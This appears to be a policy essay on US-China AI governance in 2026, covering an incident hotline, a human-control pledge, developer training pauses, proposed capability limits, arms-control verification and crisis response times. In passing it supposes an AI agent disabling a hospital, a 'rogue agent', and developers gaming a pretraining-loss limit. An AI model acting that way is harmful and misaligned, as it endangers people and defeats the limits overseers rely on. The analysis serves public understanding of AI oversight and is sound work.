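When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they told their officials to set up further talks on AI. In late September, in Washington, they agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The agreement came four months after the Beijing meeting, which is quick by the standards of the 1963 hotline, but the two governments still have to build the channel and make it work.

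The United States and China had not said what would count as an incident or who would answer the call. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* considers these the real questions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need its own system requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Melanie Sisson of Brookings added that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

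A government can use a hotline to warn only of incidents it knows about. If an American company's agent disabled a Chinese hospital and the company took 54 days to find out, Washington would be unable to warn Beijing before then. Beijing could still use the hotline to ask about the attack, which would give American investigators something specific to look for. But a hotline works only if both governments answer it. Beijing declined a call from the Pentagon during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint.

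Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The main result he announced afterward was instead that Trump and Xi had agreed on November 19 that a person should always be involved in a decision to launch a major military operation (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese summary of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that Washington had not yet published its own account. In Chinese state media, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US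 relations* (2026)).

This promise goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but neither side could check whether the other was complying. Someone watching a missile launch can't tell whether an officer approved it, and an officer who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets a day is only formally involved. The promise may still be worth having, since each government has its own reasons not to let software start a war.

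The meeting also didn't settle the dispute over chips. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced processors, and China had threatened to retaliate. After six months and three summits, the two governments had a planned channel, a dialogue and a principle about human involvement. Kyle Chan expects more talks but considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

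China may also notice the danger later than the United States does. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to produce the risks that worry Americans, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they encountered those risks. However, an official Chinese safety framework published in September warned of AI's "self-accelerating trend", so Beijing can take the subject seriously before it builds the most dangerous systems itself.

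### What the developers did themselves

A developer can respond faster than any government, because it sees its own test results and needs nobody's permission to stop. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. It would use the time to improve security and alignment, and no particular incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

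The 14-day wait slows AI development only slightly now, but it would matter more in a fast takeoff. If each generation of models takes 90 days to produce the next, the wait adds about 16 percent to that time. If each takes 30 days, it adds about 47 percent. This assumes that the company still keeps to the wait when delay would hurt it most.

A delay by one company does little to slow the whole field. If the leading developer stops for six weeks and its closest rival is four weeks behind, the best AI arrives only four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to restrain all developers equally. He has called for compulsory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees, and a ban on training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety has also improved. Congress would have to pass these measures, which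 would cause further delay.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made their own proposal on the same day. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring progress by pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text.

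Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4. He published his company's figures and offered to work together, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then improve the model that way. A limit based on loss would have captured little of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3.

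Kaplan's objection is convincing, though it counts against this measure more than against limits in general. Several measures together would be harder to game than one. Two leading American companies took only four days to move from a proposal to a technical argument about it, which is fast, but they haven't agreed on anything yet. Competition law also makes companies wary of agreeing to hold back products, so they might need government approval. Chinese developers would also have to take part, or the American companies would say they couldn't risk waiting.

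### Why AI is hard to put in a treaty

Arms control works best when inspectors can see a weapon and learn little else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI meets neither condition. The same algorithm can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, so a government can easily pass off military work as civilian. To tell the difference, inspectors would need to examine code, training data and how the armed forces use the system, which would reveal commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, in which agreements fail even when both sides would gain from restraint.

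Many proposals for a nuclear-style inspectorate for AI face the problem that inspections could expose a country's other secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a power reactor without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft. An agency that examined China's best language model might learn about its economy, cyberweapons and air defenses at once.

The argument is strongest against a treaty that forbids military uses and allows civilian ones. A treaty that capped all very large training runs would treat both alike, so inspectors wouldn't need to know what a model was for. They could count chips and measure electricity, which reveals less than reading the code. But if better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, the cap would also have to halve each year to keep blocking a dangerous model that it blocks today. Researchers can also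 develop those algorithms in places inspectors wouldn't think to visit. A cap might gain some time, but it couldn't work for decades without constant revision.

### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe think governments should stop trying to control AI itself and work on keeping military systems recognizable. They cite missiles and space rockets, which the United States and the Soviet Union deployed in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s both countries had put the missiles in hardened silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. Outsiders could then tell the two apart, although neither government had made the change for that purpose.

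Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of the leading states and AI companies. It would require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or come from development sites cut off from civilian networks. Members would follow one set of rules and impose stricter ones on everyone else. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems, because outsiders would lose access to valuable markets, or because states would help with the cost of complying. Governments would see each other's forces more clearly and could negotiate limits later. Vaynman and Volpe don't expect that one country could impose such rules alone, and they think the United States and China together are too few, since other governments and private companies also matter.

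Cold War rivals have agreed on common rules for nuclear exports. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, met in London to negotiate the rules. They published them more than three and a half years after the test, by which time the group had grown to 15 countries. It took that long even though the goods were physical, and so easier to track than software.

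A government that wants to hide a military model can leave the watermark off. Vaynman and Volpe would answer that habits of openness make cheating harder. Iran, for example, found it harder to hide its nuclear work because it had already accepted inspections. But Iran had to hide buildings and uranium, while an unmarked copy of a model may leave no trace for an inspector to find. Separate hardware would be more convincing than a watermark, at least for weapons that carry their own chips.

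Vaynman and Volpe's proposal also assumes that the great powers will reach each milestone at nearly the same time and that breakthroughs will quickly become public. People worried about a decisive lead reject both assumptions. Events in 2026 counted against the second, as developers used their best models internally for months. If both assumptions are right, no country gains a decisive lead and there is plenty of time to build a cartel. The cartel could then make war by mistake less likely by helping each side tell a military drone from a delivery drone, but it would do little to stop a country that was already far ahead.

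### Six months or 32

In the earlier examples, the warning time was six months if the leader could use its advantage quickly, and 32 months if it first had to build factories and train armies. At the speeds in the table of delays, few responses would be finished within six months.

| Response | Six-month warning | 32-month warning |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | Fits | Fits |
| Court injunction | Fits | Fits |
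| Court ruling on the merits | Arrives at the deadline, before any appeal | Fits |
| New law | Fits only if legislators have prepared it | Fits, with time to correct mistakes |
| Hotline or incident channel | Fits only if it already works | Fits |
| Rules among a few states and companies | Too slow | Too slow at the nuclear suppliers' pace, possible if talks start earlier |
| Broad treaty | Too slow | Too slow at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's pace |

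Judge Lin ruled on the merits exactly six months after the orders against Anthropic. If a race gave six months' warning, a final judgment that took this long would come too late to matter.

These comparisons assume the institution hears the news at once. If it hears 84 days late, as Australia did, a six-month warning leaves it about 98 days. That is enough for an injunction but not for the Super Intelligence Force's 120-day review. The same delay uses up less than a tenth of a 32-month warning.

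Most measures that a government can complete within six months are ones it can take alone, such as issuing orders to its own companies, stealing a rival's model, or sabotaging or bombing a data center. Reassurance takes longer because another party has to agree to it and verify it. A short warning therefore increases the danger of an attack, even if leaders would prefer to negotiate. Leaders would need to prepare the slower responses in advance, including the defenses described in AGI Rideout and pledges of restraint that might calm a rival.

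A quick measure can also give negotiators more time to agree on a slower one. If a president halted a training run for three months, and rivals could confirm that it had stopped, negotiators would have nine months instead of six. Nine months would have been long enough to sign the 1963 hotline agreement, but not to get the line working. The pause would have to apply to the leading developer, and it would do little if other projects continued in secret.

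### Whether a crisis would speed things up

The Cuban missile crisis offers some support for the hope that governments will move faster once they are frightened. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the crisis, and eight months later the two governments agreed on a hotline. In July 1963 they and Britain took ten days in Moscow to finish a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and it was in force by October.

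Work on both agreements had begun before the crisis, however. American negotiators had proposed better communications between leaders months earlier, and talks on a test ban had started in 1958. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. Fear helped leaders finish agreements that diplomats had already drafted and that countries could verify without inspectors, but a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took until six years after the crisis.

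Events in 2026 followed a similar pattern. The accord, the task force and the agreement with China on an incident channel all came within 11 weeks of OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. Each built on earlier contacts, and none required anyone to give up a capability. The first use of atomic bombs in war frightened governments far more, but the Baruch Plan it led to failed.

A decisive lead might also develop without a visible crisis. A rogue agent that embarrasses a company makes the news, but a research system that improves quietly inside a data center may not. The most alarming event could be the leader's use of its new power, and by then even a faster response would come too late. A crisis is more likely to help if it is a smaller, early accident, while governments still have months to act and usable plans.

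### The cost of haste

Governments that hurry may give up the checks they need to find out whether they are solving the problem. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government later relied on one section of it to secretly collect most Americans' phone records. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the section didn't permit this, and Congress ended the program the following month, more than 13 years after passing the act.

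Defense Secretary Hegseth cut Anthropic off three days after his ultimatum, and the written justification came later. The courts worked quickly by their own standards, but a threatened company might have given in before a judge heard its case. Smaller companies with less money for lawyers would have found it harder to hold out.

Speed doesn't always lead to coercion. The June export controls were also hasty and rested on a doubtful legal theory, but the government lifted them within three weeks. Judge Lin's quick injunction protected the company. The danger is greatest when the same officials decide whether there is an emergency, choose the target and judge when the emergency is over, because then only a slower institution can correct them.

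Before a crisis, Congress could define which signs of runaway AI progress justify a temporary halt, let a president order one within a day, and require a judge to review the evidence within two weeks. If the judge found the evidence weak, the developer would lose 15 days instead of six months.
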